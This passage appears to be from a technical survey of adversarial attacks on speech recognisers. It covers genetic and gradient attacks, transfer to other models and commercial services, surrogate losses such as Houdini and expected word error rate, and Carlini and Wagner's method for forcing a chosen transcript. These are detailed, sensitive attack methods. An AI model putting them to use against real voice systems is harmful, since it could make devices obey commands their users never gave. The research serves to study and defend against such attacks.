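The last figure is right only if each question mark counts as a word. Otherwise it is 220%. A classifier's right-or-wrong loss would give all four transcripts the same score, although the first two leave the sentence nearly intact and the last is useless to a reader.

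### When each letter is spoken, and what the decoder does

Unlike a single label, the letters of a target sentence have positions in time, so an attacker on a CTC recogniser has to settle which frames will carry which letter. Because the CTC loss covers all alignments at once, the optimisation can drift towards whichever is easiest to reach. The length of the audio also rules out some targets. DeepSpeech can output at most 150 characters for three seconds of audio, and fewer if the text has double letters, because CTC needs a blank between the two letters. An encoder-decoder model doesn't tie letters to frames in this way, but the attacker has to make it predict the end marker in the right place.

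The decoder adds a step between the network's probabilities and the text. In an image classifier, the attacker can work directly on the score that decides the label, and the output changes when the target's score becomes the highest. For DeepSpeech, a CTC loss of zero guarantees the target text, but the target can also appear while the loss is far from zero. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript matched the target once the loss fell below 10. In natural logarithms, a loss of 10 is a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the whole sentence, which can be enough when every other sentence is less probable. The attacker therefore lacks a loss that reliably crosses a known threshold exactly when the transcript changes.

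### One algorithm on both tasks

How much harder do these differences make an attack? One method has a record on both kinds of system. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a small network that sorts one-second clips into spoken commands such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go". Their attacker could see the probability of each label but not the weights or gradients, and used a genetic algorithm:

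1. Make a population of copies of the clip, each with faint random noise on some samples.
2. Score each copy by the probability the network gives to the target label.
3. Pick pairs of copies, favouring high scores, and combine the samples of each pair into a new copy.
4. Add a little fresh noise to the new copies and return to step 2, until the target label comes out on top or 500 rounds have passed.

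The noise affected only the eight lowest bits of each 16-bit sample, which is less than 1% of full amplitude. The researchers took 50 clips of each of ten commands and aimed each clip at each of the other nine, for 4,500 attacks in all. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time, with a median time of 37 seconds. Attacks without a particular target always succeeded. In a listening test, 23 people still heard the original command in 89% of the clips and the target in 0.6%.

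Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, extended the algorithm to DeepSpeech. They replaced the label probability with the CTC loss of the target text, and drew two-word targets at random from the 1,000 most common English words. They also improved the search and ran it for up to 3,000 rounds, but only 35 of 100 recordings gave the exact target. Most of the others came close, which isn't possible when a classifier outputs a single label. The average distance from the target over all 100 recordings was 2.3 character edits.

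Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, used the algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues on seven recognisers of read English. They judged a full-sentence target considerably more challenging, so they dropped the target and scored each altered copy of the recording by the model's loss on the correct text, which meant that any error counted as progress. After 2,000 rounds at an average SNR of 20 dB, the WER was between 11% and 25%, 7 to 20 points above the rate on clean recordings.

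The comparison is imperfect because the recognisers were much larger than the command network and their recordings were longer, so the algorithm had many more samples to search over as well as more outputs to choose from. With access to gradients, the same researchers made five of the seven recognisers write a chosen sentence every time, so the weak result does not mean that the recognisers were robust.

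### Seven recognisers under the same attacks

Olivier and Raj tested attacks on seven recognisers because most earlier papers had tested an attack on one or two models. Two of the seven were encoder-decoder models, one built from LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) and the other from Transformers. Two more used the encoders of those models alone, with CTC decoding. The last three were versions of wav2vec 2.0 that differed in size or in the hours of transcribed speech used for the final training. All seven were trained on the same corpus, LibriSpeech, and Olivier and Raj kept each attack's settings the same across models, except for the size of the perturbation.

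| Recogniser | Clean WER | Genetic attack, WER | Carlini–Wagner attack, exact target | Its SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 25.5% | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 24.3% | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 21.6% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 20.6% | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 13.2% | 100% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 16.6% | 100% | 35 dB |
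| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 11.1% | 100% | 32 dB |

The LSTM models resisted the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack best, giving the exact target less often and only with much louder perturbations. Under untargeted PGD, the Transformers were harder to attack than the LSTMs. Olivier and Raj could not explain the reversal. One possibility is that an LSTM is easy to disturb but hard to control, because a disturbance early in the recording carries over into later frames. A ranking of recognisers by robustness under one attack may not hold under another, and results for untargeted attacks are a poor guide to results for targeted ones.

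Encoder-decoder models were generally harder to attack than encoders with CTC. Olivier and Raj suspect this reflects the networks' greater depth rather than real robustness, since depth can make gradients less useful to an attacker. They also tried deleting the faintest frequency components, much as Wang and colleagues did with DeepSpeech, and found little effect at SNRs above 20 dB.

### Transfer to another recogniser

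The same study tested whether perturbations built on one recogniser worked on another. For PGD, the table below compares the transcript with the true text, so a high figure means the attack succeeded. For the targeted attack, it compares the transcript with the target, so a low figure means success.

| Built on | Tested on | PGD, WER to true text | Carlini–Wagner, WER to target |
|---|---|---|---|
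| LSTM, CTC | LSTM, encoder-decoder | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM, encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer, encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |

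In the first row, the two LSTM models share an encoder. The untargeted perturbation completely ruined the second model's transcripts, but the targeted one produced almost none of the target sentence. A substantial part of the target sentence transferred only between wav2vec 2.0 models. The two best pairs, at 48% and 61%, started from the same pretrained encoder.

Olivier and colleagues followed this up with a stronger attack. They optimised each perturbation on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, kept the version that worked best on a third model, and tested 85 recordings on 12 further recognisers at an SNR of about 30 dB. They measured success as one minus the WER to the target. Success was between 50% and 81% on six models, all of which had used self-supervised pretraining. In this kind of pretraining, a network learns from untranscribed speech, typically by predicting hidden parts of it,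 before it learns to transcribe. On four models without such pretraining, success was 6% to 8%. Tests on versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without pretraining confirmed that pretraining caused the higher success.

Attacks transfer between models much less easily when the target is a sentence than when it is an image label. Olivier and colleagues propose that the precision of the target matters more than the medium, and they tested this on both images and speech. On an image classifier with ten classes, they required attacks to produce the top $k$ labels in a certain order. With $k = 1$, more than 30% of the attacks transferred. As $k$ grew, transfer fell towards 10%, about the level of chance, although the attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the model they were built for. On speech, they required attacks only to add the word "But" before an otherwise unchanged transcript.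 These attacks transferred between small recognisers in 18% of cases, compared with 0% for full-sentence targets in earlier work.

The researchers propose that an attack with a precise target relies on many features of the first model, so it works on a second model only if that model shares them. Pretraining to predict the audio itself would teach different models more of the same features. The experiments fit this account, but the researchers did not directly measure how much the models' features overlapped.

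Abdullah and colleagues had expected real-world recognisers to remain safe from targeted transfer, because the long outputs and large vocabularies needed for accuracy also hinder such transfer. That expectation had failed by 2024. Fang and colleagues optimised perturbations on several different recognisers in turn, and report that all 16 open-source systems and four commercial online services they tested produced the chosen command, at average SNRs of about 20 and 22 dB. Their perturbation starts as a quiet synthetic recording of the command, so some of the success may come from speech that any recogniser would pick up rather than from a weakness that the models share.

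Untargeted attacks do not always transfer either. In 2026, Xie and colleagues trained a generator to disturb three seconds of live speech, using only what the speaker had said before. Perturbations trained on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from about 2% to 11% on average, and those trained on HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 a WER of 8%. On a small Whisper with a clean WER of about 4%, the perturbations trained on wav2vec 2.0 added only a third of a percentage point on average, and a universal perturbation added about half a point. Another kind of attack does transfer to Whisper. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters a recording's speech features and resynthesises the audio, instead of adding a signal to the waveform. Built on a small Whisper, it gave a WER of 53% on the large one, and it also transferred to recognisers outside the Whisper family. The easiest target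 is probably a private model fine-tuned from a public one. Nafez and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations damaged such models nearly as much as if the attacker had the private weights.

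## Why can the word error rate not be maximised by gradient, and what is used in its place?

An untargeted attacker usually wants the highest WER that a faint perturbation can cause, but can't find it by following the gradient of the WER, because the audio affects the WER only through the transcript. Suppose the recogniser gives the correct text, "turn off the kitchen light", a probability of 0.9, and a perturbation lowers this to 0.6. No other text can have a probability above 0.4, so a decoder that finds the most probable text still outputs the same words, and the WER stays at zero. The WER changes only when another text becomes more probable than the correct one, and it then jumps to at least 0.2, because the reference has five words.

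The WER is a step function of the value of any one audio sample, so its gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. Where the gradient is zero, the gradient-sign step leaves the audio unchanged.

Attackers therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that stands in for the task loss, the measure they ultimately care about. (They can also search without gradients, by trying changes and keeping those that raise the WER.) As a result, an attack's stated goal often differs from the function it maximises. Nafez and colleagues define success as a WER far above its value on the clean recording, but they compute their perturbations from gradients, which the WER cannot provide. *Semantic Gambit*, another recent attack, states a WER objective but trains on the CTC loss.

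To compare the substitutes, suppose that only three transcripts of the kitchen command have more than negligible probability, and that an attacker has found two perturbations of equal size, A and B. The WER is written here as a fraction, so 0.4 means 40%.

| Transcript | WER | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn off the kitchen light | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| turn on the kitchen lights | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
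| learn often a chicken flight | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

### The training loss

Most attacks use the recogniser's training loss, either CTC or cross-entropy. This loss is differentiable, the code for it already exists, and it requires only the recording and the correct text. Raising it makes the correct text less probable, and if that text becomes improbable enough, the recogniser will output something else.

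The loss is an imperfect substitute for the WER because it depends only on the probability of the correct text. That probability is 0.3 under both perturbations A and B, so the loss is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ for both, but the transcript has a WER of 0.4 under A and 1.0 under B. A loss of 1.20 does not guarantee an error either, since the recogniser still outputs the correct text if every other text is less probable.

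The loss can also keep growing without causing new errors. If ten letters of the correct text each fall from a probability of 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises by about 22 and all ten letters probably come out wrong. A single letter that falls from 0.9 to about 3 in ten billion raises the loss by the same amount but makes only one word wrong. Carlini and Wagner describe a similar problem in targeted attacks. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", minimising the CTC loss still makes the "A" more like an "A", although only the last letter needs to change.

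Encoder-decoder models add a further mismatch between the loss and the word error rate, because the loss is computed with teacher forcing, which always supplies the correct earlier tokens. Once an attacked model outputs a wrong word, its later words depend on that word, and the loss does not cover this case. The loss also does not measure how long the transcript runs on. If the model adds fifty invented words after the correct sentence, the loss reflects only the low probability of the end marker.

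An attacker can choose which tokens to include in the loss. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) describes one attack that computes the loss over a fixed window of the transcript and another that moves the window along the transcript, which spreads the perturbation over the whole sentence. The attacks raised the WER of an ordinary recogniser to as much as 90%. A recogniser trained on such adversarial examples had a WER of 55% under attack.

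For classifiers, theory ties the usual surrogate losses closely to the error rate. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) point out in *Houdini* that nobody has shown such a link between the CTC loss and the WER, and that at best the two can be expected to be highly correlated. In practice the correlation is often good enough. The PGD attack that made Whisper get nearly every word wrong only maximised the cross-entropy. The mismatch matters more when the limit on the perturbation is tight, because the attacker then has little room for changes that raise the loss without raising the WER.

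### The expected word error rate

A recogniser assigns probabilities to many transcripts, and each of these has a fixed WER. Averaging the WERs with the probabilities as weights gives the expected WER:

$$\mathbb{E}[W] = \sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\, W(y')$$

Here $y'$ runs over the possible transcripts and $W(y')$ is the WER of each against the reference. The expected WER is $0.3 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.34$ for perturbation A and 0.64 for B, so unlike the training loss, it shows that B does more damage. It also changes smoothly with the audio, because the audio affects only the probabilities, which the network computes smoothly.

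The sum has far too many terms to compute in full. However, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}[W] = \sum_{y'} W(y')\, \nabla_x P(y' \mid x) = \sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\, W(y')\, \nabla_x \log P(y' \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is itself an average over transcripts, which means that one can estimate it by drawing transcripts at random according to the model's probabilities. The estimate becomes much less noisy if one subtracts the mean WER of the sample from each WER. This does not bias the result, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the average of $\nabla_x \log P$ is therefore zero. With $I$ sampled transcripts $y_1 \dots y_I$, their WERs $W_i$ and the mean $\overline{W}$, the estimate is

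$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}[W] \approx \frac{1}{I-1} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \left(W_i - \overline{W}\right) \nabla_x \log P(y_i \mid x)$$

Dividing by $I-1$ instead of $I$ corrects for computing the mean from the same sample. An attacker who follows this gradient makes transcripts with more errors than average more probable and those with fewer errors less probable. The edit distance enters the gradient only as a number, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate it, and the CER or a measure of meaning would work just as well.

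The gradient of the expected WER points in a different direction from that of the training loss. Suppose a softmax turns the scores of the three transcripts into probabilities. Under perturbation A, a small rise in the score of "turn on the kitchen lights" raises the training loss six times as much as an equal rise for "learn often a chicken flight", because the first is six times as probable. The expected WER, however, rises almost twice as much for the second transcript as for the first (0.066 against 0.036 per unit of score). An attack on the training loss therefore tends towards the nearest wrong text, while the direction of an attack on the expected WER also depends on how wrong the text is.

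The method comes from training, which follows the same gradient downwards to change the model's weights instead of the audio. Shannon (2017), in *Optimizing expected word error rate via sampling for speech recognition*, used it on recognisers at Google, with 100 sampled transcripts per step. On about 65,000 spoken queries to Google Home, it gave a WER of 6.2%, compared with 6.6% for a standard method that minimises the expected number of wrong frames. A step took about as long with either method, since drawing samples takes little time compared with running the network. An earlier, exact way of computing the expected number of word errors had run out of memory at around 10 to 20 words.

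No published attack seems to have used the expected WER as its objective. One likely obstacle is that the samples rarely differ when the recogniser is confident. If the correct text has a probability of 0.999, there is a 90% chance that all 100 samples are the correct text. Every sampled WER then equals the mean, so the estimated gradient is exactly zero, and the attacker has the same problem as with the WER itself. The gradient of the training loss is also small here, but it is not zero, and its size does not affect a sign step.

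Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, ran into the same difficulty when training a CTC recogniser that already transcribed its training recordings almost perfectly. Picking the best candidate from each list of sampled transcripts would have lowered the WER on those recordings by only 0.007 percentage points, so the gradient was mostly noise. All four versions of the training made the recogniser worse, by 6 to 9 points. The candidates did differ on harder recordings outside the training set, where the best of 128 gave a WER of 3.5%, compared with 6.0% for greedy decoding.

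An attacker could therefore start with the training loss and switch to the expected WER once the recogniser spreads its probability over several transcriptions. Computing each $\log P(y_i \mid x)$ over all alignments, as the CTC loss does, would also help. In Novosad's measurements, this made the gradient estimate about three times less variable than using only the best alignment.

The WER also has no upper limit, so one sampled transcript full of repetitions could dominate the sum. A bounded measure such as the match error rate would avoid this.

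### Houdini

Cisse and colleagues, then at Facebook and Bar-Ilan University, wanted a surrogate that includes the task loss directly but needs no sampling. Their loss, Houdini, compares the correct text $y$ with one rival text $\hat{y}$. Write $s(y)$ and $s(\hat{y})$ for the scores that the recogniser gives the two texts, and $m = s(\hat{y}) - s(y)$ for the rival's lead. Then

$$L_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\,s(y) - s(\hat{y}) < \gamma\,\big] \cdot W(\hat{y}) = \Phi(m)\, W(\hat{y})$$

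where $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(m)$ is the probability that such a number lies below $m$. This factor is 0.5 when the two texts are level, about 0.98 when the rival leads by 2, and close to 0 when the rival is far behind.

If the scores are log probabilities and the rival is the text that the recogniser outputs, the rival is twice as probable as the correct text under both perturbations in the example, so $m = \ln 2 = 0.69$ and $\Phi(m) = 0.76$. Houdini is $0.76 \times 0.4 = 0.30$ for A and 0.76 for B.

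Since $\Phi(m)$ is a probability, Houdini never exceeds the rival's WER. If the rival is the recogniser's own output, Houdini is therefore a lower bound on the recogniser's WER, and an attacker who pushes Houdini above 0.5 also pushes the WER above 0.5. The training loss offers no comparable guarantee. As the lead grows, $\Phi(m)$ approaches 1 and Houdini approaches the WER.

For the gradient, treat $W(\hat{y})$ as a constant, since it depends only on the two texts. The derivative of $\Phi$ is the bell curve $\varphi(m) = e^{-m^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which gives

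$$\nabla_x L_H = \varphi(m)\, W(\hat{y})\, \big(\nabla_x s(\hat{y}) - \nabla_x s(y)\big)$$

A step along this gradient raises the rival text's score and lowers the correct text's score. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that the gradient remains useful even when a perturbation leaves the task loss unchanged. For a CTC recogniser, the dynamic programming used to compute the CTC loss also gives the scores of both texts.

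If the recogniser still outputs the correct text at the start of an attack, the WER is zero, so Houdini and its gradient are also zero. The attacker therefore has to use a different transcription in the formula, and Cisse and colleagues suggest the one with the second-highest score.

### What the speech experiment shows

Cisse and colleagues attacked a CTC recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2 on the 2,620 clips of LibriSpeech's clean test set. Without an attack, the recogniser had a WER of 12% and a CER of 1.5%. They compared Houdini with an attack on the CTC loss at four limits on how much any input value could change.

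| Limit | CTC attack, WER | Houdini, WER | CTC attack, CER | Houdini, CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |

At the smallest limit, Houdini causes a WER 2.3 times as high as the CTC attack does, and a CER 1.8 times as high. The WER ratio falls to 1.4 at the largest limit, partly because few correct words remain. The network takes spectrograms as input, so these limits probably apply to spectrogram values and are not comparable with limits on the waveform.

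A WER of 96% is hard to reconcile with a CER of 12%. English has about five and a half characters per word, counting the space, so a CER of 12% means about 66 character edits per 100 words. A wrong letter causes one word error, and a wrong space causes at most two. To produce 96 word errors, at least 30 of the 66 edits would have to fall on spaces. In the one untargeted transcript that the paper prints with its spectrogram, only one edit in about 13 does. One of the two rates may have been calculated in an unusual way, though both rank the two attacks in the same order.

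The published method suggests that the gain did not come from putting the WER into the loss. For one recording and one rival, $\varphi(m)$ and $W(\hat{y})$ are single positive numbers that multiply the whole gradient. Under a limit on the largest change, the method's basic step uses only the sign of the gradient, which multiplying by a positive number does not change, so a WER of 0.4, a WER of 1.0 or an arbitrary constant such as 7 would all lead to the same perturbation.

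The speech experiment also used the same rival, "Forty Two", for every clip. This text has a WER of 100% against any sentence of two or more words that contains neither "forty" nor "two", so the WER factor was 1 for nearly every clip, regardless of the recogniser's output.

The remaining difference is between the two score gradients. An ordinary CTC attack only lowers the score of the correct text, whereas Houdini also raises the score of "forty two". The gain probably comes from this margin between the two texts, but this is an inference from the formulas that Cisse and colleagues did not test. They write that they used "Forty Two" for all adversarial examples, which could include those of the CTC attack. In that case, the CTC attack would also have raised the probability of "forty two", and Houdini's only addition would have been to lower the score of the correct text. On either reading,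 the WER does not affect the direction of the step.

Fixing the rival transcript as "forty two" also weakens the lower-bound argument, because Houdini is then a lower bound on the WER of "forty two", which is 100% anyway, and not on the WER of the actual output. In the printed example, the attacked recogniser transcribed "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" as "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir". This transcript has a WER of 100%, but the bound did not guarantee that.

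A gain from the margin alone is plausible, because Carlini and Wagner report that in their earlier work on images, the choice of loss changed the size of the necessary perturbation by a factor of three or more.

### How the task loss can still guide the attack

The task loss can influence a sign step through the choice of rival, and *Houdini* gives an example from outside speech. Cisse and colleagues attacked a network that locates people's joints in photographs, where the task measure is the share of joints placed within a certain distance of the true position. As the rival, they took the highest-scoring pose that was wrong by this measure, with its joints outside that distance. After 100 steps, the share of correct joints had fallen from 89.4% to 0.57%, compared with 24.1% for an attack on the training loss. These steps also divided the gradient by its length, which removes any constant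 factor just as taking the sign does, so the measure could affect the direction only through the rival.

The equivalent for speech would be to take the most probable transcript whose WER exceeds some threshold, for instance from a beam search, and update it during the attack. The WER would also matter in an attack that sums gradients over several alternative transcripts, as the expected WER does, or over several recordings, as the search for a universal perturbation does, because it would affect how much each gradient contributes to the sum.

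On other image tasks, Houdini's advantage was smaller and less consistent. In segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, Houdini halved the score with a perturbation about 30% smaller than the training loss needed (0.0026 against 0.0037 in root-mean-square change). In targeted segmentation attacks run to completion, the two losses needed almost the same perturbation. The same was true of targeted attacks on poses, according to a table that appears only in Cisse and colleagues' preprint. At the point where half the joints were wrong, the perturbation was 0.0049 for Houdini and 0.0050 for the training loss. In NIPS's reviews of *Houdini* (2017), one reviewer concluded from the image results that the two losses perform about equally well. Another saw a clear advantage only in some cases, such as speech.

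### Could listeners hear the perturbation?

Cisse and colleagues ran a listening test with 100 attacked clips and about 100 people. Each person heard the original and attacked versions of a clip in random order, then heard one of them again and had to say which it was. The listeners were correct 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the researchers concluded that the difference is not statistically significant.

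That conclusion is doubtful. At least nine people judged each clip, giving 900 or more answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points, and 53.73% would lie 2.2 standard errors above chance, which would normally count as significant. The answers were not fully independent, since the same people and clips recur, so the true uncertainty is larger. In practice, listeners were still nearly guessing. But the 53.73% figure also appears in a comparison at a limit of 0.05, so it probably applies to the attack that gave a WER of 46.5%, not the one that gave 96.1%. One NIPS reviewer also heard buzzing in the sample files and suspected that the conversion from spectrogram back to audio caused it.

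The comparison at 0.05 was with the probit loss, an older surrogate that smooths the task loss by averaging it over many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its weights. With 20 noisy copies, this attack reached a CER of 6.0%, higher than Houdini's 4.5%, but it took 20 times as much computation and listeners could always hear the difference. The researchers suspect that the noise in the weights ended up as white noise in the audio.

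They also played attacked clips to an Android phone running Google Voice, whose model they had no access to. Google Voice transcribed the original clips almost correctly, but it transcribed one attacked clip, about a man reciting a poem, as "The fact that I can rest I'm just not sure that you heard", followed by more text of the same kind. The paper gives a few examples and no error rate, so it shows that such transfer can happen but not how often.

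### Distance between internal representations

The last substitute needs no transcript at all. A recogniser turns audio into a sequence of vectors, its internal representation, before it turns these into text. If a perturbation moves the vectors far enough from their original positions, the text will probably be wrong. Olivier and Raj attacked wav2vec 2.0 in this way by maximising

$$\|c(x+\delta) - c(x)\|_2^2$$

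where $c(x)$ is the output of the encoder for the recording $x$. They used PGD with 500 steps. The search has to begin from a small random perturbation, because at $\delta = 0$ the distance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

The attacker needs neither the correct text nor a model that can transcribe. Olivier and Raj built their perturbations on the base version of wav2vec 2.0 as it was after pretraining on untranscribed speech, before anyone had trained it to write text. They then played them to the seven recognisers from their other tests, with these WERs:

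| Recogniser | Clean | SNR 30 dB | SNR 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 48.8% | 96.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 28.6% | 82.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 6.9% | 23.5% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 7.9% | 23.2% |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 6.3% | 12.9% |

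The attack severely degraded the two recognisers that had started from the same pretrained encoder and did much less to the others. The large wav2vec 2.0, which has the same design but separately trained weights, reached a WER of only 10% at 20 dB. Quieter perturbations, built on the training loss of a base model, had given it a WER of 46% at 25 dB. Maximising representation distance therefore does not generally improve transfer. Its advantage is that the attacker needs only the public encoder on which an organisation has built its private recogniser.

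When the attacker has the whole recogniser, the training loss can still work less well than the distance between representations, even though it is closer to the task. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) found this in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They ran PGD for 300 steps on 918 recordings, once with the CTC loss and once with the distance between final-layer representations, and scaled both perturbations to the same SNR. For WavLM, a model similar to wav2vec 2.0 with a clean WER of 4%, the attacks raised the WER by the following numbers of percentage points:

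| SNR | CTC loss | Representation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 84 | 94 |
| 10 dB | 46 | 83 |
| 20 dB | 20 | 47 |
| 30 dB | 8 | 14 |
| 40 dB | 3 | 4 |

The gap looks even wider for wav2vec 2.0 at 20 dB, with 5 points for the CTC attack against 51 for the distance attack. But a second table in the same paper reverses the order for that model. In that table, an attack succeeds if the WER rises by at least 20 points and reaches at least 30%, and 78% of the CTC attacks on wav2vec 2.0 succeeded at 20 dB, compared with only 2% of the distance attacks. One of the tables probably has its columns swapped. The tables agree for WavLM, so the WavLM figures are more reliable evidence.

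Maximising the representation distance damages the transcription more than maximising the CTC loss, even though the distance ignores the text. This may be because the two losses add up differently over a recording. The CTC loss can grow without limit at a single letter, as in the earlier example with 3 in ten billion. The representation distance is an average over all frames, and the final layer ends with a normalisation that limits the size of each frame's vector. No single frame can contribute much, so the attack has to disturb many frames, and with them many words. Zhang and colleagues' attack on HuBERT also used a loss on internal representations.

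The larger disturbance inside the network also makes the distance attack easier to detect. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate attacked recordings from noisy ones, using a statistic of how each frame's vector lies among its neighbours. At 30 dB on WavLM, it could catch 95% of the distance attacks with practically no false alarms. To catch the same share of CTC attacks, it had to raise false alarms on 43% of the noisy recordings.

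Which layer to disturb depends on the aim. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, wanted perturbations that transfer. They kept the usual targeted loss on DeepSpeech 2 and added a second term,

$$1 - \cos\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x_t)\big)$$

where $E$ is one layer of a separate speech model and $x_t$ is a recording of someone speaking the target text. Minimising this term pulls the representation towards that recording instead of merely away from the original. Lower layers worked best. The researchers think that these layers capture basic acoustic patterns on which most recognisers rely, while higher layers reflect how a particular model was trained.

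Adding the term to Carlini and Wagner's attack raised the WER from 51% to 77% on Whisper large-v3, from 29% to 58% on Alibaba's commercial service, and from 45% to 76% on iFlytek's. The SNR was 8.8 dB with and without the term, so the gain did not come from a louder perturbation. But at 8.8 dB the norm of the speech is less than three times that of the perturbation, and Olivier and Raj put the lowest acceptable SNR at about 20 dB. The clips scored 1.7 on an automatic quality rating from 1 to 5. The results show that the term helps the attack transfer, but they come from clearly degraded audio.

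An attacker can also change the representations, as in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. That attack depends on a particular encoder and a particular vocoder, the network that turns the altered features back into sound. A different encoder or vocoder could change the strength of the attack and how natural the speech sounds.

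## How is a recogniser made to write a sentence the attacker chose?

A targeted attack has to make the attacker's chosen sentence more probable than any other transcription. The Houdini attack could only produce sentences that sounded like the original words. Carlini and Wagner removed that restriction in 2018, and many later targeted attacks are variations on their method.

### From a constraint to a loss

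Let $C(x)$ be the transcript that the recogniser outputs for the audio $x$, and $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ the peak level of the perturbation relative to that of the speech. The attacker wants the quietest perturbation that produces the target $y^{*}$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = y^{*}$$

The samples must also stay within the range of a 16-bit file. Gradient descent cannot handle the condition on $C$ for the same reason that it cannot maximise the WER. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with the CTC loss of the target, $L$:

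$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L(x+\delta,\, y^{*}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The constant $c$ weighs the target's loss against the perturbation's energy. They minimise the energy instead of the peak level because the peak depends on a single sample. Lowering that sample makes another one the loudest, and the search tends to oscillate. The peak level remains as a limit, $\tau$, which the attack tightens in steps:

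1. Set $\tau$ high enough that a solution is easy to find.
2. Follow the gradient back through the network and the audio features to the samples, until the recogniser writes the target.
3. Lower $\tau$ and continue from the current perturbation.
4. Stop when no solution turns up under the new limit, and keep the last one that worked.

The CTC loss gives the direction of every step, while a comparison of the transcript with the target decides when to lower the limit.

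Carlini and Wagner tested this on 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice corpus, with ten wrong target sentences for each clip, chosen at random from those that could fit into the audio. All 1,000 attacks produced the target exactly. The mean distortion was −31 dB, with a 95% range of −45 to −15 dB, which corresponds to a perturbation peak between 0.6% and 18% of the speech's peak. This range is more informative than the 100% success rate because the limit adapts to each clip, so a difficult clip gets a louder perturbation where the attack would have failed under a fixed limit.

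### The margin loss

As in the earlier "ABCX" example, the CTC loss keeps working on letters that are already right. Suppose the audio has four frames, and two perturbations give the letters of the target "ABCD" these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D | Greedy output | CTC loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First perturbation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 (X has 0.6) | ABCX | 1.52 | 0.3 |
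| Second perturbation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ABCD | 2.04 | 0 |

Four different letters in four frames allow only one alignment, so the CTC loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the four letters' probabilities. The loss is lower for the first perturbation, although only the second produces the target. Raising the probabilities of A, B and C further would make the perturbation louder without changing the transcript.

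The margin loss avoids this. Write $f_i(s)$ for the score of symbol $s$ in frame $i$, and $\pi_i$ for the symbol that the attacker wants there. Then

$$\ell_i = \max\Big(\max_{s \ne \pi_i} f_i(s) - f_i(\pi_i),\; 0\Big)$$

This is the lead of the strongest rival over the wanted symbol, and it is zero once the wanted symbol is ahead. In the first row of the table, only the fourth frame has a positive loss, so the attack changes only what is needed to turn X into D. (Carlini and Wagner's paper prints the two terms in the opposite order. That version would be zero while the wanted symbol is behind and positive once it leads, which contradicts their own explanation.)

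To use this loss, the attacker has to know which symbol belongs in which frame, and there are far too many alignments to try them all. The attack therefore runs in two stages. The first is the CTC version above. Its result already makes the recogniser write the target, so the most probable symbol in each frame gives a workable alignment. The second stage fixes that alignment and starts from the first stage's perturbation, with

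$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_i c_i\, \ell_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

Each frame has its own weight $c_i$ because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest character, so it would push the easy ones more than necessary.

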